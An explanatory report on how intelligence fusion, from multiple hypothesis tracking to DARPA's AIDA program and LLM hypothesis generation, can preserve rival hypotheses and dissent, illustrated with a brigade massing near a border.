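# Designing AI intelligence fusion to preserve rival hypotheses and dissent

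## What intelligence fusion does and where rival readings are lost

Intelligence fusion combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate or account of a situation. For example, a radar plot, a satellite photograph, an intercepted phone call and a message from an agent may all concern the same military unit. Software has long combined the data from radar and other sensors. In recent years, intelligence agencies have also begun giving parts of the written work to large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and can write, summarize and answer questions.

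The evidence usually fits more than one explanation. In principle, analysts keep all the candidate explanations, or hypotheses, under consideration until there is reason to prefer one. Fusion works against this because it produces a single account. Much of the narrowing happens before any analyst or commander looks.

### From collection to the commander

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers entrust observation and interpretation to a service that can look where they cannot. The usual diagram of this work has five stages: collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination. Collection yields raw reporting, which is the image, intercept or source report before anyone has interpreted it. In processing, software or specialists make the raw reporting usable by translating the intercept, finding the vehicles in the image or locating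 the transmitter. Fusion falls between processing and analysis and overlaps both. Analysts then judge what the combined material means, write up their findings and send them to a commander, who may read a report or look at a common operational picture, the shared map-like display of forces and events that a headquarters uses.

Some practitioners think this diagram is outdated. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* describes it as a product of the industrial era that AI should replace rather than speed up, and *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, outlines teams of people and AI systems that continuously revise their conclusions as data arrive. The stages are still convenient for finding where a reading is lost.

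Fusion covers two different jobs. Track fusion combines measurements of physical objects into tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position, motion and identity. Engineers know roughly how far each radar or camera errs, vehicles have limits on speed and turning, and a new measurement often arrives soon enough to correct a bad estimate. Report fusion combines written and spoken reports into an account of events, such as which unit is present, who ordered it there and what it is about to do. No instrument measures intent, the sources may be mistaken or lying, and analysts seldom have a calibrated error rate for them. The observation that would settle the question may not arrive until the attack begins. Report fusion also uses the tracks, so if a tracker miscounts vehicles, the analyst receives the wrong count as a fact about the enemy.

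### A brigade near a border

Suppose a brigade moves toward a border, and a commander on the other side has one reserve force to place. The brigade may be on exercise (H1), preparing an attack (H2), or feinting to draw forces away from elsewhere (H3). The commander's staff has three pieces of evidence: massed vehicles (E1), a field hospital moved forward (E2), and unusually open radio traffic (E3).

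E1 does little to separate the hypotheses, because exercises, attacks and shows of force all need vehicles. E2 somewhat favors attack, since an army that expects casualties wants surgeons nearby. But large exercises also rehearse medical support, and a careful deceiver would move a hospital to suggest an attack. E3 somewhat disfavors attack, because units about to attack usually keep their radios quiet, while an exercise has less need for secrecy and a show of force is meant to be noticed.

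The right response also depends on which hypothesis is true. If the brigade is on exercise, the reserve can stay where it is. If an attack is coming, the reserve should move to face it. If the activity is a deception, the enemy wants the reserve to move there. An account that concludes "attack likely" and leaves out H3 would therefore push the commander toward that move.

### Where an alternative can vanish

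Fusion has to discard some readings. Ten detections can be matched one-to-one with ten objects in more than 3.6 million ways, and no staff could read every account consistent with a week of reports. The problem is which readings fusion discards and whether anyone later in the process can recover them.

Rival readings are first lost when software matches detections to objects. A drone counts forty vehicles at a crossroads at two in the morning, and half an hour later a radar picks up forty vehicles ten kilometers to the east. These could be one column that moved or two separate columns. A simple matcher keeps only the best-fitting pairing, so E1 becomes either forty vehicles or eighty. This matters for H3 because driving the same column in a loop is an easy way to make a force look bigger. If the matcher opens a new track on each lap, the analyst sees a larger brigade, with no sign that a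 smaller one was possible.

Names cause the same trouble in text. Reports may refer to one unit by its number, its commander's name or a nickname, and software merges the mentions that seem to match into a single entity. Suppose one report describes a training hospital of empty tents near the border, and another describes a hospital with surgeons and blood supplies at a depot far to the rear. If the software merges the two, the database will show a fully staffed hospital near the border, which no source reported and which supports H2. Failing to merge can also mislead. If one forward hospital is recorded under two names, the database will show two, making the army look much more like it expects casualties.

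Ranking can hide a hypothesis even though it deletes no reports. An analyst, or an LLM working for one, queries a database and reads the top ten or twenty of several hundred reports. The search software typically scores each report by its resemblance to the query. If the query is for signs of an attack near the border, reports about ammunition and hospitals come first, while a local newspaper's notice of road closures for the annual exercise ranks sixtieth. The notice goes unread, and H1 loses its best evidence because of how the query was worded.

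Summaries then shorten whatever passed the ranking, and qualifications are easy to cut. "The operators talked so freely that they may have wanted listeners" can become "heavy radio traffic", which keeps E3 but removes the reason it pointed to H3. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, worries more broadly that generative AI may push analysts toward "the most common or mainstream interpretations". This is plausible, but she argues it from theories of cognition and reports no experiment. Readers also cannot tell what was removed. A reviewer could ask a human author which source supports each sentence and which rival explanations they weighed, but SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes generated assessments that have the layout and confidence language of finished intelligence and no recoverable record of either.

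The display can hide an alternative that has survived every earlier stage. A conventional map symbol has one position and one label, so a system that still holds H1, H2 and H3 internally may show the commander only the leading hypothesis. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* makes the related point that polished visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. Edmondson writes in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed and legibility make restraint harder to sustain over time, and that this pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error. If he is right, a headquarters could work under this pressure for a long time without noticing.

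Some of these losses are harder to repair than others. A commander who distrusts the display can ask what else the staff considered, but nobody can ask about a pairing that the matcher never saved. A new analyst or second AI model that starts from the merged database inherits its record of a fully staffed hospital.

### Independence and disagreement

That last problem decides how much a second opinion is worth. A channel is a route from evidence to judgment, with its own sources, its own processing and its own judge, who may be a person or a model. Independence is the degree to which one channel's error tells you nothing about another's. For channels A and B, full independence means

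P(A wrong | B wrong) = P(A wrong).

Suppose two channels each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10 cases out of 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 case (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) and both are right in 81. They therefore agree in 82 cases, and the agreed answer is right about 99 times in 100. If all their errors instead come from a single shared source, they agree in all 100 cases, but the agreed answer is right in only 90, which is no better than one channel alone.

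A common cause is anything two channels share that can make both fail together, such as a source, a training set, a prompt or a vendor. Error correlation measures the resulting tendency of the channels to go wrong on the same cases and in the same direction.

Disagreement is a separate property. Suppose two LLMs read the same database, which contains the wrongly merged hospital. One concludes that the brigade is preparing an attack, and the other that it is on exercise and rehearsing its medical support. The brigade is in fact staging a show, so both are wrong, and both have accepted a hospital that no source described. Staff who listened to the argument might well believe they had considered the alternatives. Conversely, if the brigade really were on exercise, a photo interpreter and a human source inside it might both report that because it was true, and their agreement would be no reason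 to doubt either of them.

So a single pair of answers can't show whether two channels are independent. Establishing that requires either a series of cases with known outcomes, to check whether the channels' errors coincide, or a record of where each channel got its evidence and what happened to that evidence on the way.

### What US rules require on alternatives

The main American rule on alternative hypotheses is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common policy for the US intelligence agencies. The fourth of the directive's nine tradecraft standards is that analytic products "should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses". ODNI considers this particularly important when a major judgment involves significant uncertainty or complexity, or when an unlikely event would have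 a large impact. Products should discuss matters such as each alternative's assumptions, likelihood or implications for US interests, and should name indicators that would change its likelihood. If an assessment of the brigade led with H2, it would therefore also set out H1 and H3, and might name ammunition leaving the depots as an indicator.

Two other standards bear on dissent. Under the sixth, a product should put a clear main message up front and acknowledge significant contrary information. Under the seventh, it should bring significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, to the customer's attention. These duties apply to the finished analytic product, so an analyst who faithfully assesses every alternative in front of her complies even if the matcher or the search ranking removed the evidence for another one. ODNI also lets agencies adapt the standards to a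 product's purpose and production timeline, which leaves room for less thorough treatment under time pressure. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* rejects as a misconception the objection that such tradecraft cannot keep pace with operations at the Army's lower echelons.

ODNI's technical amendments to Directive 203 since 2015 concern annual training for analysts and the role of the Analytic Ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias and politicization. They do not change the standard on alternatives. There is no public sign of a substantive revision in 2025 or 2026. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list, still dated Directive 203 to January 2, 2015 when a researcher copied it in July 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the technical amendments. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* provides somewhat better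 evidence. It reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) 2026 guidance on judging a combatant's will to fight still directs analysts to Directive 203.

A separate directive on AI, number 505, dates from January 17, 2025. *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* recommends that the analytic standards cover data inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. The Cipher Brief essay says the AI directive includes provisions meant to help close that gap, but judges them insufficient.

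### How far AI has entered the work

AI has gone furthest where data are plentiful. *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes National Security Agency software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, which lets analysts sift millions of intercepts and focus on the fraction that seems relevant. It also describes Project Maven, a military program that applies computer vision to imagery. The piece reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, and that AI combined targeting data to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in the 38-day air campaign against Iran. That pace, about 340 targets a day, leaves little time to consider other readings of each one.

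The use of AI to write analysis is more recent. On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the report was written "without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". None of these accounts gives the report's subject or identifies who posed the question and chose the sources, so it is hard to know how much of the process the AI ran.

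Ellis also announced AI "co-workers" for the agency's analytic platforms, which Semafor reports will reach all of them within two years. They are to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, while people keep the important decisions. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. If one model both drafts and checks, its check is hardly independent, because whatever kept H3 out of the draft may also keep the model from flagging its absence. But The Cipher Brief's tradecraft essay stresses that AI tools can now test a conclusion against competing hypotheses at scale, which used to take analysts a lot of time.

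The CIA has continued to adopt AI since April. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reports that the agency has reorganized its acquisition and technology offices, and that a new Directorate of Mission Systems handles cybersecurity and data infrastructure. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" to emerging technology. The DIA set up a permanent organization in March to centralize its AI expertise.

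Ellis said in his April speech that the CIA wants to diversify its AI vendors so that no single company can constrain its operations. Diversifying might also provide the mix of models that Pfaff recommends, alongside human judgment, to keep analysts from converging on the same conclusions. But models from different vendors can still use the same merged database.

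## Tracking objects under several hypotheses at once

In the crossroads example, the two sightings, ten kilometers and half an hour apart, could be one column or two. A tracker can keep both hypotheses, give each a probability, and wait for later detections to help show which is more likely. This is called deferred commitment, and the standard method for it is multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT).

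Donald Reid, an engineer at Lockheed, published the method in 1979. In Chong and Reid's *Birth Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2024), an interview, he recalls describing the idea to another tracking researcher, Yaakov Bar-Shalom, who called it reasonable. He also says he never had a complete tracking program, only enough code to draw the paper's figures. Chong, Mori and Reid reviewed the method's first forty years in the *Journal of Advances in Information Fusion* (2019). They trace its appeal to naval surveillance in the 1970s. Sensors reported ships so rarely that analysts often couldn't tell from position alone which contact belonged to which ship, so it helped to wait for a contact that also included identifying features.

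### From one scan to the next

Sensors report in scans, such as one sweep of a radar or one frame of video. For each scan, the tracker first predicts where every known object should be. If the column was driving east at 20 km/h, it should be ten kilometers further east after half an hour, give or take a few kilometers. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a noisy measurement, weighting each by its reliability.

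The tracker then discards impossible matches, a step called gating. If a group of trucks averages at most 50 km/h, the tracker won't match it to a detection 60 kilometers away half an hour later. The gate is usually a limit on statistical distance, which is the gap between the detection and the predicted position, relative to the expected error in that gap. A track with a less certain position therefore gets a wider gate.

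The tracker then forms association hypotheses from the remaining pairings. *An algorithm for tracking multiple targets* (Reid, 1979) allows each detection to come from an object already being tracked, a new object, or a false alarm. A known object may also go undetected. An association hypothesis is one consistent set of origins for all detections so far. In the standard version, no two objects can share a detection.

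Scoring comes next. Each new hypothesis extends an old one by a single scan, and Reid's recursion computes its probability from the old hypothesis's probability and the new scan. In simplified notation:

P(new) = P(old) × L ÷ C

L = a^f × b^n × (1 − d)^m × (the product of d × g over all matched detections)

- P(old) is the probability of the old hypothesis before this scan, and P(new) is the probability of its extension after it.
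- L is the likelihood of the scan, which measures how well the new hypothesis predicts what the sensor reported.
- f is the number of detections that the hypothesis treats as false alarms, and a is the density of false alarms, the number expected per unit of area.
- n is the number of detections that it assigns to new objects, and b is the density of new objects.
- m is the number of known objects that it says the sensor missed, and d is the probability that the sensor detects an object that is there.
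- g measures how close a matched detection falls to its track's predicted position. Written out, g = N(z − Hx, B), a bell curve of spread B evaluated at the gap between the detection z and the measurement Hx that the track predicts.
- C is the sum of P(old) × L over all the new hypotheses, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

Finally, the tracker prunes hypotheses with low probabilities and merges those that have become nearly the same. Merging loses little when, for example, two hypotheses differ only about a stray echo from an hour ago and now place every vehicle in the same position.

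The crossroads example treats each column as one object and ignores the possibility that the forty vehicles were a false alarm. Suppose that after the radar scan (scan 1), hypothesis A, that one column moved, has a probability of 0.6, and hypothesis B, that there are two columns, has a probability of 0.4. In scan 2, the drone returns to the crossroads and finds a column there. The likelihood of this detection is only 0.1 under A, because the crossroads should be empty, and 0.5 under B, because a column may well still be there.

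- A: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- B: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The sum, C, is 0.26. Dividing by C gives about 0.23 for A and about 0.77 for B, so B has overtaken A as the leading hypothesis. A tracker that had committed to A after scan 1 would now be left with the less likely hypothesis and no record of B.

### Choosing at once, or averaging

The simplest alternative is global nearest neighbor assignment, which finds the set of pairings with the smallest total distance and discards the rest. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes this as fast and effective in relatively unambiguous scenes, but notes that it commits to one hypothesis even when several are plausible. At the crossroads, a tracker using this method would link the radar detection to the drone's column. When the drone then finds vehicles at the crossroads again, the tracker can only classify them as a false alarm or a new column.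 It might reach the right count of eighty but with a false history, in which forty vehicles drove east and another forty appeared with no known origin.

Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) averages the alternatives. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) gives the update for each track as

new estimate = prediction + K × (β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + …)

Here yⱼ is the gap between detection j and the prediction, βⱼ is the probability that detection j belongs to this track, and β₀ is the probability that the sensor missed the object. These probabilities add up to 1. K, the gain, sets how far the measurements move the estimate. Suppose the tracker predicted that the column would stay at the crossroads, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the radar detection and 0.4 to a miss. If the radar is accurate, K is close to 1, and the estimate moves 0.6 × 10 = 6 kilometers east, to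 a stretch of road where no sensor has seen a vehicle. JPDA also widens the uncertainty it reports, so a careful reader would know not to trust the position, but could not recover the two places where the column might be.

Averaging the alternatives is sensible when they differ by a few meters, but much less so when they call for different responses. If one hypothesis is an exercise and another is an attack, an average of the two is not useful.

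### Keeping the numbers down

With two tracks and two detections, all within each other's gates, a scan can be explained in 14 ways. If later scans look the same, each explanation has at least 14 continuations, so there are at least 196 hypotheses after two scans and 2,744 after three. *Relationship between Finite Set Statistics and the Multiple Hypothesis Tracker* (Brekke and Chitre, 2018) notes that Reid's original method outputs all the hypotheses with their probabilities, and that every practical version has to simplify it. Gating removes many pairings. Clustering lets the tracker solve two groups of vehicles separately if they are far enough apart that no detection could belong to both.

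A third way to reduce computation is to look only for the best hypotheses. According to ISIF's review, early search methods for this often gave unsatisfactory results. Cox and Hingorani (1996), in *An efficient implementation of Reid's multiple hypothesis tracking algorithm*, used an algorithm that Murty had published in 1968. It finds the best assignment of detections to tracks, then excludes parts of that assignment and solves again to get the second best, and continues until it has the k best, leaving lower-ranked assignments unexamined. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas listing every assignment would take exponential time.

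Track-oriented MHT keeps a tree for each possible object instead of carrying whole hypotheses from scan to scan. Each branch is one history the object might have had, and its score is the logarithm of how much better a real object explains the branch's detections than false alarms do. When someone needs an answer, the software looks for the set of branches with the highest total score in which no two branches share a detection. Finding the exact best set is very hard for large problems, so most systems use an approximate solution.

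The trees still grow, and most track-oriented systems control them with N-scan pruning. The tracker traces the branches of the current best hypothesis back N scans and deletes the branches that had split off by then. *Autonomous Angles-Only Multi-Target Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (2020) notes that decisions more than N scans old are then final. MHT therefore still commits to its decisions, but later than a nearest-neighbor tracker does.

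### What the extra hypotheses buy

*Variational PMB filter via coordinate descent Kullback-Leibler divergence minimisation* (García-Fernández and Xia, 2026) provides the cleanest recent comparison, because its trackers share the same models and differ mainly in how they handle the hypotheses. In the simulation, four objects come close together midway through the run, when one of them disappears. One tracker kept up to 200 hypotheses, another used plain averaging much like JPDA's, and a third kept only the single best assignment. A fourth also averaged, but first rearranged the objects within each hypothesis so that it combined those that matched best. The table gives each tracker's average error over 100 runs, combining position errors, missed objects and false objects.

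| Chance of detecting an object in each scan | 200 hypotheses kept | Rearranged, then averaged | Plain averaging | Single best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.66 | 2.83 |
| 90% | 2.68 | 2.83 | 3.07 | 3.54 |
| 80% | 3.18 | 3.28 | 3.62 | 4.81 |
| 70% | 3.66 | 3.67 | 4.03 | 5.82 |
| Computing time | 4.2 s | 1.9 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |

Committing early to one assignment does more harm when the sensor is worse. Keeping 200 hypotheses instead of only the single best assignment cut the error by 17% when the sensor detected nearly everything, and by 37% when it missed three detections in ten. Tracking 200 hypotheses took about 14 times as long, but the total of 4.2 seconds for 101 scans on a laptop is only about 0.04 seconds per scan.

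The column for rearranged averaging is more relevant to preserving rival readings. At 70% detection, rearranged averaging has practically the same error as the tracker with 200 hypotheses and takes less than half the time. An engineer who cares only about this error measure could reasonably choose this method, and the system would then have no alternatives to show anyone. Tests like this one score only the estimate, so a tracker gains nothing by keeping the true reading in second place.

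*Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (2026), by Draves, Ahmed and colleagues, simulates a satellite constellation tracking clustered aircraft that slowly separate. The multiple hypothesis tracker (MHT) quickly resolved all the objects with nearly perfect associations, while a nearest-neighbor tracker performed poorly at first and tended to create duplicate tracks. Duplicate tracks can make a brigade look larger than it is. The comparison somewhat favors MHT because Draves and colleagues scored its final hypotheses, chosen using data from the whole run, against the nearest-neighbor tracker's scan-by-scan choices.

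Video trackers have begun to use a lighter form of the idea. *ARC-SORT* (2026) describes a tracker that keeps a doubtful labeling for a short time and swaps the two identities if the other match fits later frames better. The tracker was scored on HOTA, which measures out of 100 how well a tracker finds objects and keeps their identities straight. On the public test servers, this step raised the score from 61.1 to 62.1 for videos of dancers and from 80.8 to 81.8 for sports. The gains are modest, and half of the ambiguous episodes in the validation videos lasted no more than one frame.

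Evidence from real sensors is harder to interpret. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) reports that, on coastal radar, a system with a multiple-hypothesis component held tracks on faint vessels slightly better than a relative of JPDA. But the system follows faint vessels with a separate component that works differently, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the multiple hypotheses.

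Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. In *GPU-GLMB*, Balakrishnan, Barik and colleagues (2025), one of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran a tracker with 20 objects and up to 100 hypotheses on a server graphics processor. Updates almost always took less than the 0.1 seconds required for real-time use. They got this speed partly by letting one object produce several detections, so the software could sample the pairings of objects and detections in parallel. The simulated convoy produced no false alarms, which made the test easier.

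### Where the method fails

Pruning can delete the correct hypothesis. *Multi-Scan Implementation of the Trajectory Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter* (2019) states that N-scan pruning assumes ambiguity is resolved within the window. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) cites a finding that a window of three scans was near-optimal on a benchmark problem. Suppose the crossroads tracker uses a three-scan window, the drone doesn't return until the tenth scan, and the scans in between favor neither hypothesis. A still leads at 0.6 when the window closes, so the tracker deletes B, which had a 40% chance of being true. The drone's second visit then comes too late to restore B. For a radar that sweeps every ten seconds, three scans last half a minute, and an enemy staging a deception can easily wait longer than that.

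Draves and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their tracker drops hypotheses below a minimum score and then keeps a limited number for each group of objects, with a higher limit for groups it hasn't yet resolved. Even so, its best hypotheses used fewer than 80% of the tracks that the individual satellites supplied, because it had discarded those with confused early associations. These included most of the tracks available for one aircraft, so the estimate lost the second viewing angle it needed to fix the aircraft's position, and drifted. The near-perfect associations are partly a result of discarding the difficult data.

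A list of 200 hypotheses may also contain little variety. The 200 most probable could all have a single column moving east and differ only in which faint echoes are classed as birds, leaving out the two-column reading. Ranking by probability does not prevent this, so a designer who wants variety has to make it a separate requirement.

If the commander must place the reserve before the drone returns, the better answer after scan 2 comes too late. At that point A is still ahead, but the tracker can offer only odds of 0.6 to 0.4, and most systems don't pass even those on. ISIF's review says that displays usually show only the best hypothesis, since the alternatives are not easy to find. The picture can therefore jump when a different hypothesis takes the lead, which operators find disconcerting. At the crossroads, they would see one column become two with no warning that this was possible. One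 remedy is to smooth the display by delaying it, which makes the jump less jarring but doesn't show the alternative.

Alternative hypotheses are also lost when trackers share data. According to the same review, sending several hypotheses over a network takes more bandwidth than sending the original measurements, so nearly all practical systems send only one. If a tracker gave "one column" a probability of only 60%, a neighboring headquarters would still receive just that hypothesis.

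### Many hypotheses, one channel

A and B are rival hypotheses, but they come from the same detections and the same formula, with the same values for detection probability, false-alarm density and column speed. If mud slows columns to 10 km/h, the tracker overrates every hypothesis in which the column covers 10 km in half an hour. Adding more hypotheses that use the same values doesn't correct the speed.

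Deception makes this worse. If the enemy had left inflatable decoys at the crossroads, the drone would have been about as likely to report a column there under A as under B, and the probabilities should have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4. The tracker raised the probability of two columns to 0.77 because the simple form of Reid's recursion assumes that false alarms have a constant density across the area, even though the enemy chooses where to put decoys.

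The probabilities don't show this problem because C makes them add up to 1 across whatever hypotheses the tracker still has. If the tracker had already pruned B, A would have had a probability of 1.0 after scan 2 despite fitting the new detection badly. For the same reason, 0.77 is the probability of two columns only if the sensor models are right and the truth is among the surviving hypotheses. A staff officer who reads 0.77 as the chance that there are eighty vehicles near the border is trusting the drone, the radar and the motion model.

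## Building rival accounts of events from documents and images

A tracker can keep open whether there are forty vehicles near the border or eighty, but it can't represent why they are there. To explain why, software has to combine reports and images into an account of events, and to preserve rival readings it has to produce several accounts. A major public attempt at this was Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA), a program that the Pentagon's research agency announced in April 2017 (DARPA, 2017) and has since completed.

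### How separate analyses produce a false consensus

DARPA's *AIDA* web page says that analysis of each medium, such as text or images, often happens separately and ends with one interpretation. Alternatives are dropped for lack of evidence, even when nothing contradicts them. Combining the separate analyses only at the end can then produce an "apparent consensus" that isn't a true one.

Suppose an imagery analyst, a radio analyst and a reader of agents' reports each assess the brigade near the border and put attack at 40%, exercise at 35% and feint at 25%. If each passes on only the favorite, the commander hears that all three expect an attack. If they pass on all their numbers, the staff can multiply the three probabilities for each explanation, assuming that the three bodies of evidence are independent and that each analyst began with equal odds on each explanation. The products are 0.064,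 0.043 and 0.016, which rescale to 52%, 35% and 13%. Attack is therefore only slightly more likely than not, even though all three analysts favored it.

DARPA wanted an engine that would keep alternative interpretations and combine information from different media earlier. The engine could even feed a hypothesis back to the image and text software as context, changing the software's prior probabilities. This might help identify a blurry truck, but the identification would no longer be independent of the hypothesis. If the software labels the truck an ammunition carrier because the hypothesis of an attack made that label more probable, the label is not new evidence of an attack.

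### From documents to hypotheses

The US standards institute, NIST, tested the systems. Its *TAC/TRECVID Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA 2018 Evaluation Plan* (2018) divides the work into three stages. The first trial used documents about the Russia-Ukraine conflict of 2014–15.

The first stage extracts entities, events and relations from each document and records them as a knowledge graph. Each point in the graph is an entity or event, such as a person, a vehicle or an attack, and lines connect each event to its participants. Every item must come with a reference to its supporting evidence, which may be a passage of text, a box drawn on an image or a shot from a video.

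The second stage merges the document graphs into one, while keeping several interpretations and a confidence value for each. In the earlier hospital example, the merged graph could hold both "one hospital" and "two hospitals", whereas an ordinary database would have to choose one. But the 2018 plan gave this stage no access to the raw documents, so software had to decide whether two hospitals were the same without reading the sentences about them. NIST said the rule protected data providers' intellectual property. Bisk and Chalupsky (2023), in *OPERA*, the final report of a team from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California, call the barrier the "membrane" and say it simulated security restrictions.

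The third stage receives a question and returns a ranked set of hypotheses. Each is a connected, internally consistent piece of the merged graph with its own confidence value. OPERA's program for this, HypGen, first looked for the people and places in the question, then for events linked to them. It formed every combination of candidates for the different roles, discarded those that fitted the question badly, and added related events to the rest.

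HypGen then ranked the results by a method called maximum marginal relevance. In its standard form, each new choice maximizes

score = λ × fit − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest hypothesis already chosen

where λ sets how much fit counts against variety. With λ at 0.5, a near-copy with a fit of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.025, while a different account with a fit of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.2. The second therefore gets the place. A tracker's list of its 200 most probable hypotheses has no such rule.

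### What limited AIDA's results

For the 2019 test, the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which prepares language data for research, wrote "prevailing theories" that summarized the narratives in the documents. Assessors judged each system's hypotheses on correctness, coherence, and how much of a theory they covered. OPERA ranked well on coverage because HypGen accepted very loose matches, but some other teams did better on correctness and coherence. OPERA did best on a graph that LDC's annotators had built by hand, which suggests that the automatic graphs limited its performance. Another team, GAIA, claimed in *GAIA at SM-KBP 2019* that it had achieved "highly competitive performance" on all three tasks.

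In the 2020 test, on the crisis in Venezuela, one question was who had killed a named woman at a protest in April 2017. Bisk and Chalupsky describe the hypothesis scores as "quite low" for all teams, even with lenient matching, and as particularly bad for OPERA. These were F1 scores, which combine the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that are returned.

Some causes were ordinary bugs, and HypGen also couldn't infer that a neighborhood of Caracas was in Venezuela. Most of the trouble came from errors that grew along the pipeline. OPERA's tool for finding an event's participants scored an F1 of about 40 out of 100 on a standard dataset, or about 70 if it was told which phrases to consider. If each link in a hypothesis independently had a 70% chance of being right, a five-link hypothesis would be entirely right only 17% of the time. Merging made this worse,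 especially with articles that listed many separate stories. When asked who had killed a protester named Miguel Castillo, HypGen found him in the graph but no event connected to him, so it combined unrelated deaths and demonstrations from around the country.

DARPA then let the teams "puncture the membrane" and use document text. OPERA ran HypGen on each document separately, ignored the merging across documents, and combined results only when their texts were similar. Its F1 rose substantially on three questions that the organizers had held back. This result is awkward for a program about fusion, because the accounts improved when the software fused less. A single article is coherent because its author has already chosen one story. But a feint may become apparent only when someone compares the open radio traffic in one report with the empty tents in another, and a system that works document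 by document can't make that comparison.

In the last phase, on COVID-19, systems no longer assembled hypotheses. They extracted claims from single documents, recorded the person or outlet making each one, and grouped claims that supported or refuted each other. *GAIA* (Freedman, Chang and colleagues, 2023), that team's final report, also describes the work as identifying conflicting claims. This approach suits disputes in which someone states each side's position. In the border example, a newspaper may claim that there is an exercise and a ministry may claim that an attack is coming, but nobody is likely to announce a feint, so the method would probably miss that hypothesis.

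The final scores again depended on extraction. OPERA's ranking software came first on 6 of 10 versions of the measure when it used another team's extracted claims, but finished in the middle when it used OPERA's own.

### Language models on the same task

LLMs can read the documents directly and write hypotheses without a graph. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. The answer key contained 15 hypotheses. GPT-4 developed hypotheses freely in one condition and followed a fixed series of steps in the other. They compared GPT-4 with novices recruited online for an earlier study.

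| | Hypotheses covered (of 15) | Of these, in full detail | Key facts covered | Of these, in full detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4 | 4 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4, free | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

GPT-4 proposed more of the right hypotheses than the novices did, but cited far less of the evidence. In the answer key, one character deposited checks drawn on a particular account at a named bank. In one extracted version, this became only "financial ties" between the two people, which an analyst could hardly check. The results come from one small puzzle and an old model, so the size of the gap means little.

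*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, a much larger test with 988 cases from science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations. For each case, software took a finished report, removed its conclusions, and left the facts for a model to explain. Experts audited 60 cases and passed 92% of them. Models must give several hypotheses in only 363 cases, those outside the sciences, and a single hypothesis in the other 625.

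An LLM judge compared models' answers in pairs, in both orders, on criteria that included grounding in the facts, breadth and distinctness. These comparisons produced ratings with a starting value of 1500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 led the 15 models at about 1654 and 1653, followed by GPT-5.4 at 1631, and the weakest model scored 1290. Experts' rankings from 1,500 comparisons closely matched the judge's (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement was much weaker in biomedicine.

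Zhong and colleagues also tested the models on the cases with a library of 12 structured techniques from intelligence analysis, including the analysis of competing hypotheses. They describe the effect as mixed, ranging from a gain of 88 points to a loss of nearly 60. Some of the working notes they inspected covered several explanations, but the model submitted only a few of them, a pattern they call candidate compression.

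But their full ratings are more encouraging when split by type of case. With the techniques, 11 of the 15 models did better on average across the three fields that require several hypotheses, while 12 did worse across the three that require one. Brigade-like problems belong with the first group, so the overall average understates how well the techniques work for this purpose. GPT-4's poor results with fixed steps may be due more to those steps, or to the model, than to structure in general.

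A third design returns to the graph. In *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026) treat a hypothesis as a logical query that should retrieve exactly the things observed. They score it by Jaccard similarity, the number of items both observed and retrieved divided by the number observed, retrieved or both. If the staff observed three units moving and a hypothesis retrieves those three plus one that did not move, the score is 3/4.

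HypoAgent uses a small trained model to propose a query. It runs the query's parts separately to see which ones miss the observations, and searches the surrounding graph for better connections. An LLM then revises the query or changes the conditions for the next proposal, for up to three rounds. On two biomedical graphs and one general-knowledge graph, the best version scored 0.885, 0.826 and 0.945, compared with 0.758, 0.704 and 0.810 for sampling the small model repeatedly without this diagnosis.

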